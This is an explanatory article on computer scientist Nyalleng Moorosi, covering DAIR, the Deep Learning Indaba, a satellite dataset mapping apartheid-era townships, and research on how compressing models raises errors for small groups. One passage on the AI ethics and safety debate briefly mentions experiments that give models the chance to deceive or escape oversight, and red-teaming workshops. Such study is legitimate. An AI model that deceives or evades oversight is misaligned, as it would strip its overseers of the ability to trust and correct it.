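# Nyalleng Moorosi on AI in Africa: data, uneven errors and the debate over AI risk

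## Who Nyalleng Moorosi is and where the work comes from

Nyalleng Moorosi is a computer scientist based in Lesotho and a senior researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit that Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. She is also a founding member of the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual African conference on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples. Much of her research concerns people whom AI systems serve badly because the data contain few of them or describe them wrongly. Her co-authored papers include one that presents a dataset of satellite images for tracing the legacy of apartheid in South African neighbourhoods and one that tests how shrinking a model affects its errors. She has argued publicly that AI worsens harms that existed before it.

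### From a South African laboratory to Google

Before moving into research, Moorosi was a software engineer at Thomson Reuters and a computer science lecturer at the University of Fort Hare in South Africa, according to the notes for GCP Podcast's *DL Indaba*, a 2018 episode of Google's cloud computing podcast that she helped host. She then joined the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), South Africa's national science laboratory, which runs mainly on government money.

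Her projects there had little in common except the method. She worked with park rangers to prevent rhino poaching. She analysed election sentiment with the South African Broadcasting Corporation, estimating from large amounts of text how people felt about parties and candidates. She also searched for biomarkers, measurable signs of disease, in the proteins of African cancer patients. CERN's *Moorosi, Nyalleng*, a biography from her Google years, adds a project with local academics on spatial apartheid, the racial and economic separation of neighbourhoods created by apartheid law and still visible in South African cities. The biographies name partners for this work but give no results, so they don't show how well the tools worked.

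She kept working on the last of these subjects after she left the job. By 2020, when she spoke at the Applied Machine Learning Days conference in Switzerland, she was at Google, using satellite images to study African cities. The paper on the apartheid dataset, which Gebru co-wrote, came out in 2021.

Descriptions of Moorosi's exact position at Google differ. In the 2018 podcast, she said that she had recently joined the Google AI team bound for Accra, Ghana, and was pleased that she could continue doing machine learning while living in Africa. She had not yet moved there. The Accra laboratory was Google's first AI centre on the continent, BusinessDay reported soon after it opened, and its head, Moustapha Cisse, said its main goal was to advance the science of AI in Africa. Techpoint Africa's *How Google is driving artificial intelligence for Africa by Africans* captions a photograph of Moorosi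 "team member at the Google AI Accra Centre". The 2020 conference also listed her with the Accra team.

Yet the 2021 satellite paper lists her affiliation as "Google Research, South Africa". A 2024 biography from DS-I Africa, a consortium for health data science, places her first at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and then on the company's Ethical AI team. She may have begun in the Accra laboratory as part of Google Brain and later changed both team and country, which would reconcile these accounts, but none of the biographies dates a transfer. There is still good evidence that she belonged to the Accra team, including her own words and two descriptions from the period.

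Margaret Mitchell founded Google's Ethical AI team and Gebru co-led it, as Gebru explained in an interview that Google published. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that two Google research leaders had approached her at a 2017 workshop of Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers in the field, and that she thought it would be good to help with the company's planned Accra office. Moorosi, her colleague at Google, was also active in Black in AI.

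### DAIR

Google and Gebru parted in December 2020, in a dispute that involved a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says that Google fired her. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2022), she said she knew that many large technology companies would blacklist her and that working at the others would be very difficult. Instead, she founded her own institute. O'Brien, who interviewed her, described its purpose as AI research from the perspective of the places and people most likely to experience the harms. Gebru also complained in the interview that the priorities of the big companies, and the social media platforms that run on their AI, served Africa and other regions poorly.

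At DAIR, the people at risk of harm are supposed to shape the research question from the start, whereas a company laboratory typically develops a general method and asks afterwards whom it fails. Researchers can stay where they live instead of moving to a technology hub. DAIR is also designed to be independent of the companies, but as a small nonprofit it has far less computing power and cannot see inside commercial systems as the companies' own staff can.

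DAIR's *Nyalleng Moorosi* lists Moorosi as "Research Fellow" in its heading and as a senior researcher in the text below. The DS-I Africa biography also uses "research fellow", so the two titles seem to refer to the same post. DAIR describes her interest as building models that "center populations often regarded as peripheral". Outside the institute, she belongs to the A+ Alliance, an international coalition against gender bias in AI, and sits on the governing board of the CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation concerned with communication in crises. CDAC Network's *Nyalleng Moorosi* lists her as a co-founder of the Indaba, while DAIR uses "founding member". The difference is minor because the conference had a group of founders.

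### The Deep Learning Indaba

*Indaba* is the isiZulu word for an important community meeting. The founders had attended the large international machine learning conferences and noticed how few people from Africa took part. Vukosi Marivate, one of the founders and another former CSIR researcher, recalled in the 2018 podcast that they first planned for 50 people and then considered 200. About 700 applied. The organisers expanded the event to roughly 330 participants from 22 African countries and held it in 2017 at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg.

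The second meeting, at Stellenbosch in 2018, drew around 550 people. Moorosi spoke there at an evening session on women in machine learning, and in the podcast she likened the conference to a yearly pilgrimage. She said her most inspiring moment of the week was the Maathai Award, a prize for African uses of machine learning that have social impact. The winner, Yasin Musa Ayami, was developing an app for village savings groups in Zambia. Most of the groups' members were women who kept accounts on paper. Ayami had found that many of them could not easily use a smartphone app, and was planning to replace it with a text-based service for ordinary phones. Ayami intended to add machine learning later, once there were records from which to build credit profiles. The Indaba's organisers wanted to encourage people to start from a local problem in this way and then choose the tool.

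An attendee writing for iAfrikan (2025) reported that over 1,000 people from more than 40 countries attended the 2025 meeting in Kigali, Rwanda. That is about three times as many as attended the first Indaba. For the first time, people could also take part online, without needing a visa or paying for travel.

The 2026 meeting took place in August at Pan-Atlantic University in Lagos. The organisers had forecast more than 1,000 participants from 45 countries, according to Brand Times' *Deep Learning Indaba 2026* (2026). Marivate, who delivered a keynote, gave no attendance figure afterwards in *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its people* (2026). Deep Learning Indaba (2026) received 67 proposals for workshops and sessions and accepted 22.

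The network reaches most people through its local chapters, called IndabaX, rather than through the main event. In 2018 the chapters ran in 13 countries and drew over 1,000 people, three times as many as the first Johannesburg meeting. Marivate reported that by 2026 they covered 47 of Africa's 55 countries. The early chapters had few resources. Ayami, who organised the Zambian one, had to pay for the venue and the computers, could not get the universities' support and could take only about 60 people.

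The theme in Lagos was "Sovereign Intelligence", which Deep Learning Indaba (2026) defined as Africa's ability to build, steward and understand its own systems, data and scientific direction. The sponsors included DAIR, but also Google DeepMind, Google Research, Microsoft Research and Apple. This complicates the aim a little, because a movement for African control of AI still relies in part on the companies whose dominance it hopes to reduce, one of which Moorosi herself has worked for.

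### How a model learns, and what it takes for truth

Both of the studies that Moorosi co-authored depend on how a model learns from labelled data. Suppose a researcher wants a program that can identify the kind of neighbourhood shown in an aerial photograph. Nobody can write down reliable rules for this, so the researcher collects many photographs and labels each one, for example as "suburb" or "township" (a neighbourhood, usually on a city's outskirts, to which apartheid law confined Black, Coloured or Indian residents).

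The model is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. At first the weights are more or less random and so are the guesses. A training program runs a photograph through the model, compares the guess with the label and computes a loss, a number that is large when the two disagree. It then works out in which direction to nudge each weight so that the loss falls, makes the nudge and goes on to further photographs. In symbols, training looks for weights *w* that make the average loss small:

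L(*w*) = (1/*n*) × Σ loss(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is the *i*-th of *n* photographs, f_w(x_i) is the model's guess and y_i is the label. To check the result, the researcher measures how often the model gives the right label for photographs not used in training.

The labels y_i are the ground truth, meaning whatever the researcher treats as correct. Somebody assigned each label to a neighbourhood, and it can be wrong. If a government map puts a township in a vaguer category, training will push the model to repeat the mistake. Testing will not reveal the mistake if the test labels come from the same map, because the model's wrong answers will count as correct.

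Another problem is that the average in the formula can hide errors concentrated in a small group. If 100 of 10,000 photographs show informal settlements, a model that gets all 100 wrong and the rest right is 99 per cent accurate. Anyone who looks only at the overall score will think the model is excellent, but the people in the settlements will get nothing from it.

Moorosi told Techpoint Africa that an algorithm represents its intended users more accurately when its makers use more diverse data. This helps with the problem of averaging errors across groups, because a group with more examples counts for more in the loss. It helps less with faulty labels, because adding more photographs labeled from the same mistaken map reinforces the mistake.

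The Accra team also intended to design models compact enough for devices with little memory, because feature phones, the cheap kind without a full smartphone system, made up 60 per cent of phones sold in Africa in 2017. Shrinking a model therefore matters in practice to African users, but it raises a question of fairness if the errors it adds fall mostly on small groups.

### AI ethics and AI safety

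This kind of work is usually called AI ethics, or research on present harms. Researchers study systems already in use and ask who is harmed by their errors and who can object. For example, they can count a face recognition system's false matches, compare them between groups and talk to the people the police stopped.

People who worry about catastrophe often use "AI safety" in a narrower sense, to mean work on the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, societal collapse or a permanent loss of human control. No such catastrophe has happened, so researchers cannot estimate its likelihood by counting past cases. Instead, they reason about how capable systems might behave, run experiments that give models the chance to deceive or to escape oversight, and make forecasts. Critics say these forecasts rely on too many assumptions and draw money and attention away from people who are being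 harmed now. Defenders of the work reply that a disaster of this size has to be prevented before there are any victims to record, so waiting for the kind of evidence ethics researchers are used to would mean waiting too long.

AI ethics and AI safety overlap more than the quarrel between them suggests. A model that learns to satisfy a faulty label and a powerful system that pursues a badly specified goal fail in a similar way, because each does well on the measure its makers chose and badly on what they wanted. Both fields also need outsiders who can test a company's systems and publish what they find. In Lagos, "AI safety" was the heading for workshops on red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures, with attention to African cultures and conditions. An ethics researcher could have run the same workshops. The two fields do disagree about how much weight to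 give a harm that is uncertain but enormous, and better test methods will not resolve that.

### The public record

The sources for Moorosi's views on these matters are few. They are co-authored papers and a handful of interviews and talks, with little long-form writing of her own. In the 2018 podcast she mostly asked other people questions, which limits what it shows of her own views. The biographies from CERN, DAIR and the CDAC Network share whole sentences, so they count as a single source when they agree on a detail.

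Moorosi made her early comments on African AI while she worked for Google, on a Google podcast and in an article about Google's new laboratory, both unlikely places for criticism of the company. The papers are more considered, but each had several authors, and a reader cannot tell who wrote or pressed for a given sentence. Gebru, DAIR's founder, has been far more outspoken in public, but a shared employer is weak evidence that Moorosi holds the same opinions, especially on catastrophic risk, where people who agree about present harms often disagree.

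## Mapping the legacy of apartheid from satellite images

Under the Group Areas Act of 1950, the government forcibly moved people into townships and allotted them small, uniform plots. Parliament repealed the apartheid laws in 1991, but many townships still look the way planners laid them out, with houses packed into a grid and little green space. From the air, Tembisa, a township of more than half a million people near Johannesburg, looks clearly different from neighbouring Kempton Park, which has large houses, leafy streets and golf courses. Yet the government classes both as "formal residential areas", according to Mozilla's 2022 podcast episode *AI from Above*.

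Officials knew that townships differed from other planned neighbourhoods. The 2001 census instructions, which the World Bank keeps in its data library, describe township houses as usually standing on smaller plots, many of them the same size and shape. But the instructions group townships with every other planned neighbourhood under the heading of urban formal areas.

The government uses the census to allocate public spending, so classing townships and suburbs together hides how badly townships lack clinics, schools and parks, according to MIT Technology Review's *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (2024). This may overstate the effect of one label, since a census also collects data on households' circumstances, which an analyst with detailed tables could use to find poor areas. But the land-use classes alone can't show how townships have grown or whether they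 are catching up with the suburbs.

Raesetje Sefala, who grew up in a township in Limpopo province, chose this problem for her master's degree and later led a paper on it. *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid* (Sefala, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) presented what its authors described as the first public dataset suited to the subject. Moorosi is the fourth of the five authors. She hired Sefala at the CSIR in 2018 and was co-advising her at DAIR by 2024. The authors did not state who did which part of the work, so Moorosi's share in the method is unknown.

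### Building the labels

The team obtained 6,768 satellite images from South Africa's space agency, covering the whole country in every year from 2006 to 2017. They labelled only the 550 images from 2011, because their land-use map came from that year's census. They give the resolution as 10 metres per pixel in one place and 2.5 metres in another. Only 2.5 metres is plausible, because at 10 metres per pixel the 550 images would cover South Africa about twenty times over.

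The map divided the country into 103,576 enumeration areas, small census units of about 100 to 250 households, each with one of 11 land uses. To separate townships from suburbs, the team listed the 1,655 larger places that contained "formal residential" land. It recruited ten graduate students who had grown up in the nine provinces, two of them in KwaZulu-Natal. Each student went through the whole list and marked the townships, often after asking relatives or people who lived there. The team labelled a place a township if at least three students had marked it, or if one had and Wikipedia or another source also listed it as a township.

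A land-use map shows what an area is for but not where people have built on it, so the team used data from the electricity company Eskom and the CSIR, with 12,515,847 points, one for each building in the country in 2011. Eskom's staff had located the buildings by looking at satellite images, without field visits. In checks of the 2007 version, at most 1.34 per cent of buildings were missing from an urban sample, but up to 17.39 per cent of the points in a rural sample were false.

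Sefala and colleagues widened each point into a circle, laid the circles over the enumeration areas and gave each circle the land use of the area beneath it. They then merged overlapping circles of the same type and labelled everything outside the circles "background", meaning land without buildings.

They chose the radius by trial and error, looking for a circle that would cover an average suburban house and its yard, and settled on 0.0007 degrees, or roughly 75 metres. In a crowded township the circles overlap, but the circle around a lone farmhouse covers nearly two hectares, so any measurement of land made with the dataset exaggerates the built-up area of thinly settled places.

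The team did this on very little money. A comparable map of the Chesapeake Bay watershed in the United States, an area about one-seventh the size of South Africa, took ten months and cost $1.3 million. Sefala had a scholarship, a Google research award with computing credits, support from DAIR and a graphics processor she won for the best poster at the 2018 Indaba.

### Cohen's kappa and the three rounds

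The team revised the labels in rounds, training a model on them, looking at its mistakes and changing the data. They used a U-Net, a neural network that assigns a class to every pixel, and worked on 19 of the 550 images. They needed a better measure than accuracy to judge each round, because background makes up 97.61 per cent of the pixels in the final dataset and would dominate the score.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

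κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pixels on which the model and the labels agree. The chance agreement, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if the model assigned classes to pixels at random but used each class as often as it does now. It equals the sum, over all classes, of each class's share of the labels multiplied by its share of the predictions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

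Suppose that 90 of 100 pixels are background and 10 are township. A model that labels every pixel "background" has an accuracy of 0.90. Its chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, so its kappa is 0. A second model correctly labels six of the township pixels but also labels four background pixels "township". This model is far more useful, though its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 0.92. It labels 90 pixels "background" and 10 "township", so its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and its kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

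The table gives the results of the three rounds. The last column follows from the other two figures by rearranging the formula.

| Labels | Accuracy | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration areas only, 12 classes | 61% | 0.0151 | about 60% |
| With buildings added, 12 classes | 92.94% | 0.6299 | about 81% |
| With buildings, merged into 4 classes | 96.14% | 0.7578 | about 84% |

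In the first round, the model did little better than chance. Farmland made up 57 per cent of the training pixels, and an empty field looks much the same whether the government has set it aside for farming or for industry. Adding the buildings solved most of this problem, because the model had to recognise clusters of houses instead of what bare ground was officially meant for.

For the last round, the team merged classes that looked alike. Suburbs, smallholdings and farms became "wealthy", while townships, informal settlements, villages and collective living quarters became "non-wealthy". Shops, industry, parks and buildings on vacant land became "non-residential", and background stayed as it was. Part of the rise in kappa comes from no longer counting certain mistakes, such as taking a farmhouse for a smallholding. This was reasonable, since the team doubted that even a person could tell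 the two apart from above. But the final classes don't separate townships from villages or informal settlements, even though the project set out to make townships visible.

An earlier result shows that accuracy can mislead. In her master's dissertation, *Using satellite images and computer vision*, Sefala (2020) reported an accuracy of only 57.45 per cent on 12 classes, lower than in the first round above. But the model's kappa, which allows for chance, was 0.4326, much better than in the first round.

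### Unseen provinces and change in Gauteng

A model might learn what particular cities look like and fail on others. To check for this, Sefala and colleagues trained models on eight provinces and tested them on the ninth, once for each province. They reported an average kappa of 0.77 for U-Net and 0.70 for DeepLabV3+, a similar network, although their province-by-province figures for DeepLabV3+ average 0.72. U-Net's scores ranged only from 0.75 in the Northern Cape to 0.81 in North West. The models may have transferred so well because apartheid planners used similar layouts across the country. However, the test labels came from the same map and students as the training labels, so both sets shared any systematic mistakes.

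The team then applied the dataset to the question it was made for, running a U-Net trained on 2011 images of Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, on images from 2017. By their estimate, about 60 per cent of the vacant land developed between those years had become wealthy housing and about 30 per cent non-wealthy housing. They had no labels for 2017, so they could not measure the error, and they called the results preliminary. But they cited a separate study of the province, by Samy Katumba and David Everatt, which also found that wealthy formal housing dominated construction.

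The exact shares are not very reliable. By the same estimate, only about 45 per cent of the pixels classed as wealthy in 2011 were still classed as wealthy in 2017. Suburbs don't change that fast, so much of the apparent change is probably error. The team compared the model's 2017 predictions with the 2011 labels, so any mistake by the model could show up as change. The images from the two years also differed in resolution.

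Shopping malls were spreading quickly in Gauteng and may also have distorted the result, because the model may have counted some of them as wealthy housing. When the team trained a U-Net on the other eight provinces and tested it on Gauteng, it classified only 58 per cent of non-residential areas correctly and often mistook the rest for wealthy neighbourhoods or background.

### Wealth, memory and the press figures

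The dataset contains no income data, so the team inferred wealth from the type of neighbourhood, after checking house prices on property websites. Some townships now have wealthy households, and some collective living quarters near business districts cost almost as much as suburban homes. Every building on farmland counts as wealthy, presumably including farm workers' cottages. The labels can therefore support statements about types of neighbourhood, but not about the people in a given house.

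The students also had to remember what places were like in 2011. The team thought the most likely mistake was leaving a township labelled as a suburb. Such errors would put poorer places in the wealthy class and make the difference between the two classes look smaller than it is.

MIT Technology Review wrote that the team had collected "millions of satellite images", but the paper's count is 6,768. The team cut the images into small squares because a computer can't easily process such large images whole. They made 1,869,840 squares from 100 images for one set of experiments, and in *Raesetje Sefala CV 2021*, Sefala mentions software for handling over 10 million images. The "millions" are almost certainly squares. The dissertation's 698,544 "satellite images" equal exactly 99 full images, each cut into 84 rows of 84 squares.

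The magazine also reported that over 70 per cent of South African land is vacant. In the paper, 97.61 per cent of pixels are background, a class that DAIR's website calls "vacant land". Sefala may have used a different area or definition for the lower figure, but the paper contains no calculation that produces it. Neither number measures how much land is available for housing, because wheat fields and mountainsides also count as land without buildings. Ndifuna Ukwazi, a land-rights group in Cape Town, has addressed that question more directly. After five years of research, it published a map of 2,700 parcels of vacant or underused public land in the city.

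The magazine's claim that townships have much less land than suburbs is also hard to find in the paper. In the 19 images used to refine the labels, townships cover about 294 million pixels and suburbs about 118 million. Across the whole dataset, wealthy and non-wealthy neighbourhoods take up nearly equal areas, at 1.18 and 1.07 per cent of pixels. The inequality is more likely to be in land per household, which a researcher could calculate only by adding population figures.

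### Misuse and access

Banks could avoid townships by using the same maps that help health departments find them. In an interview with Mozilla (2022), Sefala gave the example of lenders and insurers who set a customer's interest rate or premium based on their neighbourhood. Sefala and colleagues also warned that police or armed forces could combine the data with other images to choose targets, including for drones.

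For this reason, DAIR allows only non-commercial use and asks people to request the files through a form. According to the paper, the form includes questions about the intended use. DAIR can then refuse an insurer that is honest about its plans, but the form can't stop someone who lies or passes the files on. DAIR has also put the labels on a web map, where residents can report neighbourhoods they think are wrongly classified. These reports are a useful check on labels made from memory. But a loan officer could also use the map to look up a single address without filling in a form, so the restrictions mainly make bulk use harder.

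### Use since release

Machine learning researchers were among the first to use the data. Sefala, Gebru and colleagues, again including Moorosi, released a version for a competition as *The Legacy of Spatial Apartheid Machine Learning Challenge Data* (2023). The contest ran through July and August 2023, according to its page on CodaLab, a site that hosts such events (*The Legacy of Spatial Apartheid Machine Learning Challenge*, 2023). Sefala published the four-class dataset on Harvard's data repository in February 2024 as *The Legacy of Spatial Apartheid Dataset* (2024).

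The use most directly relevant to policy began in January 2024, when DAIR gave the data to the Human Sciences Research Council, a South African policy research body. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that the council was using the data to advise the government on budgets for HIV treatment. Sefala said officials can't allocate resources realistically without knowing where the townships are and how fast they are growing. There appears to be no public account of what the council recommended, and no evidence yet that the data changed any budget or improved anyone's treatment.

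The policy change Sefala most wanted was for the government to stop classing townships with suburbs. Statistics South Africa's *South African Census 2022, 10% Sample* (2024), the public sample from the next census, sorts places into urban, traditional and farm areas, with no class for townships. To protect confidentiality, the agency does not release the 2022 data by enumeration area, and researchers have to ask for a somewhat coarser layer. Updating the 2011 labels would therefore take negotiation with the agency as well as new images.

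South Africa still needs newer maps. Its funds for urban development follow a census that takes place only every ten years, according to *Mapping informal settlements with AI* by UNITAC, a United Nations technology programme for cities. UNITAC works on the problem in eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban. In 2022, nearly a quarter of the municipality's population lived in informal areas.

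### Settlement mapping in 2026

Researchers now have much better data to work with. In *Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a Google DeepMind product that combines optical images, radar and climate data into 64 numbers for each 10-metre square of land, updated every year. Small models can learn directly from these numbers, without a large network to process the images. The team tested the approach in 12 cities, including Cape Town.

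Their best results came from training on the same city in several years. On parts of the city held out from training, the median F1 score, which combines missed slums and false alarms into one figure with a maximum of 1, was 0.616. Training on other cities worked less well. Sefala's team had labels from people who knew the places, but the labels here came from another model's predictions, so the score partly measures how well one model's output matches another's.

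Radar helps distinguish formal from informal houses in Kenyan cities, where both often have the same corrugated metal roofs and look alike to an ordinary camera. Aligned walls in a planned street reflect radar strongly back to the satellite, while irregular buildings scatter it. *Context-Aware Slum Mapping in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Chepkilot, Memar and Gamba, 2026) added measures of this disorder to optical images and reached an overall accuracy of about 81 per cent in Nairobi and Eldoret, compared with 70 per cent for a standard method. The models transferred poorly to Kigali, in Rwanda, without local training data.

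Both studies look for slums or informal settlements, which do not include formal townships. Houses in a formal township stand in straight rows, so a method that looks for irregular layouts could easily class it with the suburbs, as the census does. Better images and models would make the South African map cheaper to update, but someone would still have to identify the townships.

### Documenting health data

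Moorosi also worked on how to record such decisions about data. She and nine colleagues at Google Research wrote *Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022), which adapts the datasheet, a questionnaire about a dataset's origins and suitable uses, to medical data. They interviewed 21 experts and tried their version on three public datasets: hospital records, clinical trial data and smartphone tests. The experts worried most about missing background information, subjective labels and the rules for who gets into a study. The most widely used disability scale for multiple sclerosis, for example, was based on men in US Army hospitals during the Second World War. The apartheid dataset has its own datasheet, which is less common than it should be. When *Healthsheet* was written, the paper that proposed datasheets had 574 citations, but few of the researchers who cited it had produced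 one.

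## How compressing a model shifts errors onto small groups

Developers compress a trained model so that it fits on devices with little memory, uses less battery and downloads faster over a slow connection. A language model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, more memory than most phones have, and 4 gigabytes at four bits per weight. Cheap phones, which Google's Accra team planned to design for, need much smaller models than that.

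In 2020, while both were at Google, Moorosi and Sara Hooker studied whether compressing a model disadvantages particular groups of people. They contributed equally to the resulting paper.

### Pruning and quantization

Pruning removes some of a model's weights. The usual method, magnitude pruning, is based on the assumption that the weights closest to zero matter least, because multiplying an input by a number near zero adds almost nothing to the result. The training program adjusts the weights for a while, sets those closest to zero to exactly zero, and continues training so that the rest can compensate. It repeats these steps until it has removed the share the developer wants, such as 90 per cent.

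Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one less precisely. With *b* bits, a weight can take only 2^b different values, which is 256 for eight bits and 16 for four. In the simplest version, the software finds the smallest and largest weights in a group, spaces the permitted values evenly between them and rounds every weight to the nearest one:

s = (w_max − w_min) / (2^b − 1)

ŵ = w_min + s × round((w − w_min) / s)

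Here s is the distance between neighbouring values and ŵ is the rounded weight. If the weights range from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.300 becomes 0.302 with eight bits and 0.333 with four. One error of this size has little effect, but errors in millions of weights can change an answer, most easily where the original model scored two answers almost equally.

### How an average hides the damage

Suppose a model makes predictions about 10,000 people, 200 of whom (2 per cent) belong to a small group. Before compression, it gets 20 of those 200 wrong (10 per cent) and 392 of the other 9,800 (4 per cent), so its overall accuracy is 95.88 per cent.

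Now suppose that compression doubles the small group's errors to 40 and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The overall error rate rises by each group's share of the data multiplied by the change in its error rate:

0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 10 percentage points = 0.2 percentage points

Accuracy falls to 95.68 per cent, which most developers would accept for a much smaller model. If the compressed model also made 20 fewer mistakes on the majority, accuracy would not change. Background pixels distorted the accuracy scores for the apartheid maps in much the same way.

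### The blond-hair experiment

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, looked for this effect in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, to predict whether a person had blond hair. The task has no practical use, but it made a good test because hair colour and sex were closely linked in the data. Blond women made up 14 per cent of the training images and blond men only 0.85 per cent. (CelebA's labels are "male" or not and "young" or not.)

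The team pruned models at six levels, removing from 30 to 99 per cent of the weights, and tried two kinds of 8-bit quantization. Training involves chance, so they trained 30 models for each level of compression. Average accuracy was 94.73 per cent without compression, 94.07 per cent after pruning 90 per cent of the weights, 93.39 per cent after pruning 95 per cent and 90.98 per cent after pruning 99 per cent. Both kinds of quantization gave 94.65 per cent.

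The team then separated the errors by sex and age. A false positive is a person without blond hair whom the model labels blond, and a false negative is a blond person whom it labels not blond. The table compares the original models with versions that had 95 per cent of their weights removed, the only compression level for which the paper gives exact rates by group.

| Group | False positives, original | False positives, pruned | False negatives, original | False negatives, pruned |
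|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.73% | 3.08% | 22.03% | 29.57% |
| Men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 62.65% | 67.92% |
| Women | 4.12% | 4.39% | 19.09% | 26.78% |
| Younger people | 2.59% | 2.67% | 21.35% | 28.57% |
| Older people | 3.18% | 4.32% | 24.47% | 33.13% |
| Younger men | 0.81% | 0.86% | 60.45% | 66.02% |
| Older men | 1.12% | 2.25% | 66.87% | 71.53% |

The paper's figures for younger and older women are identical to those for all younger and all older people. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the effect on older women is unknown.

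Hooker and colleagues emphasised the false positives, which rose by 49.54 per cent for men and 6.32 per cent for women, relative to each group's starting level. False positives doubled for older men. They linked this to the shortage of blond men in the training data and argued that compression maintains the overall score by giving up accuracy on rare cases.

The explanation does not fit these figures very well. False positives among men involve only men who are not blond, and the error rates imply that these were about 98 per cent of the men in the test images. A shortage of blond men should mainly increase false negatives among men, but false negatives rose more for women, by 7.69 percentage points against 5.27 for men. However, the original models already missed most blond men, which limited how far that rate could rise. After pruning, the number of blond men correctly recognised fell by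 about 14 per cent, and the number of blond women by under 10 per cent. Counting both kinds of error, the error rate rose by about a quarter for each sex.

Whether pruning hurt men or women more depends on the measure, but the result by age is clearer. Older people's overall error rate rose by 36 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for younger people, and both kinds of error rose more for older people.

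### Compression Identified Exemplars

Hooker and colleagues could make these comparisons because CelebA has labels for sex and age. Most datasets lack such labels, which are expensive and raise privacy concerns, so the team proposed a way to find the affected images without them. They called an example a Compression Identified Exemplar if the predictions of a set of compressed models diverge from those of a set of uncompressed ones.

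They measured this divergence in two ways. The simpler one takes the most common label from each set of models and counts the image as an exemplar if the two differ. The other gives every image a score, called the taxicab distance:

d = Σ |b_i − v_i|

Here b_i is the number of uncompressed models that chose label *i*, and v_i is the number of compressed models that did. Suppose 28 of 30 uncompressed models label a woman blond, but only 12 of 30 compressed models do. The most common label changes, and the distance is |28 − 12| + |2 − 18| = 32. If the count for another photograph drops from 29 to 17, most models still label the person blond, so the simpler test misses the change. The distance is 24, however, which could put the photograph high on a ranked list.

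By the simpler test, the number of exemplars grew from 555 at 30 per cent pruning to 8,754 at 99 per cent. Quantization produced just over 400. Under-represented attributes were more common among the exemplars than in the data as a whole. The uncompressed models were also only about 50 per cent accurate on these images, no better than chance.

The paper proposed that people audit these images. A specialist would look through the highest-ranked ones, work out what they had in common and add labels where needed. This could reveal a problem with older men, for example, even if nobody had thought to check that combination of age and sex in advance.

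However, an exemplar shows only that the compressed and uncompressed models disagree. With two possible labels, one side must be right, and sometimes it is the compressed models. *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021) also pointed out that not every exemplar is a problem, and proposed measures of bias that don't require training many models. Developers can now do a similar inspection on screen with *Compress and Compare* (2024), a tool that can sort images by how much compression changed their error rate. Neither approach can show how compression affects people who are missing from the data, such as people in Lesotho if a dataset has no photographs from there.

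Moorosi also worked on measuring representation when software picks a few items from many, as an image search does. *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2020), on which she is third of eight authors, proposes separate scores for diversity and inclusion. The diversity score measures how closely the mix of people in the results matches a chosen target for characteristics such as gender or race. The inclusion score measures how well the results represent a particular user, and runs from −1 to 1, with scores near −1 for stereotypes and near 0 for few or no matches. For example, a search for "construction worker" could return pictures of several genders that are diverse but not inclusive of women, because the men are at work on modern sites while the women appear as toys, clip art or historical nostalgia. Developers can combine the scores by taking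 the average or the lowest. Taking the lowest makes it harder for good results for most people to hide bad results for a few.

### Later tests on faces and speech

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh challenged the 2020 result most directly in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), using the same dataset and network. They found that bias did not rise significantly until a model had lost more than 90 to 95 per cent of its weights. They trained their main models longer and on all 40 labels at once, and they removed the smallest weights across the whole network, whereas the earlier team had pruned layer by layer. Accuracy did not fall even at 99 per cent pruning, so careless pruning may explain some of the damage found in 2020.

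But the two teams measured different things. Iofinova and colleagues mainly used bias amplification, which compares a group's share of the people a model labels as having an attribute with its share of the people who actually have it. If women make up 90 per cent of the people wearing earrings but 94 per cent of those the model labels as wearing them, the score is 0.04. Because the score compares shares, it can stay level while errors rise for everyone.

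Models that Iofinova and colleagues trained on a single label, as in the 2020 experiment, were more biased before pruning, and pruning did little to change that. The team also found that Compression Identified Exemplars were mostly images the original model was uncertain about, so a developer can review those first without training dozens of models to find the exemplars. When the team corrected the most uncertain 5 per cent of predictions by hand, average bias amplification in their most heavily pruned model fell by 23 per cent.

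Compressing a speech recogniser can harm some speakers even when its average accuracy improves. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, connected the speech recogniser Whisper to a language model and then removed some of Whisper's layers. Removing two of the 32 layers improved the overall word error rate from 21.6 to 21.1 per cent but raised the rate for Black speakers from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent. Removing eight widened the gap between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points. Black speakers were the largest group in the test, with 7,799 of the 26,417 recordings, so an average can hide harm to large groups as well as small ones.

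The same team found no hidden damage in smaller versions of Whisper, whose overall score worsened immediately. In a second dataset, relative gaps between accents stayed about the same. The team trained each system only once, so the small changes after the first cut may partly reflect chance.

### Language models and African languages

Compression has erratic effects on bias in language models. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how often a model gave different groups a favourable outcome. For one Llama model, the score for the gap between groups rose from 6.1 to 13.8 with a common 8-bit method, but fell to 0.2 when the same method used four bits. According to the literature review by Kolluri and colleagues, two direct comparisons found pruning riskier than quantization.

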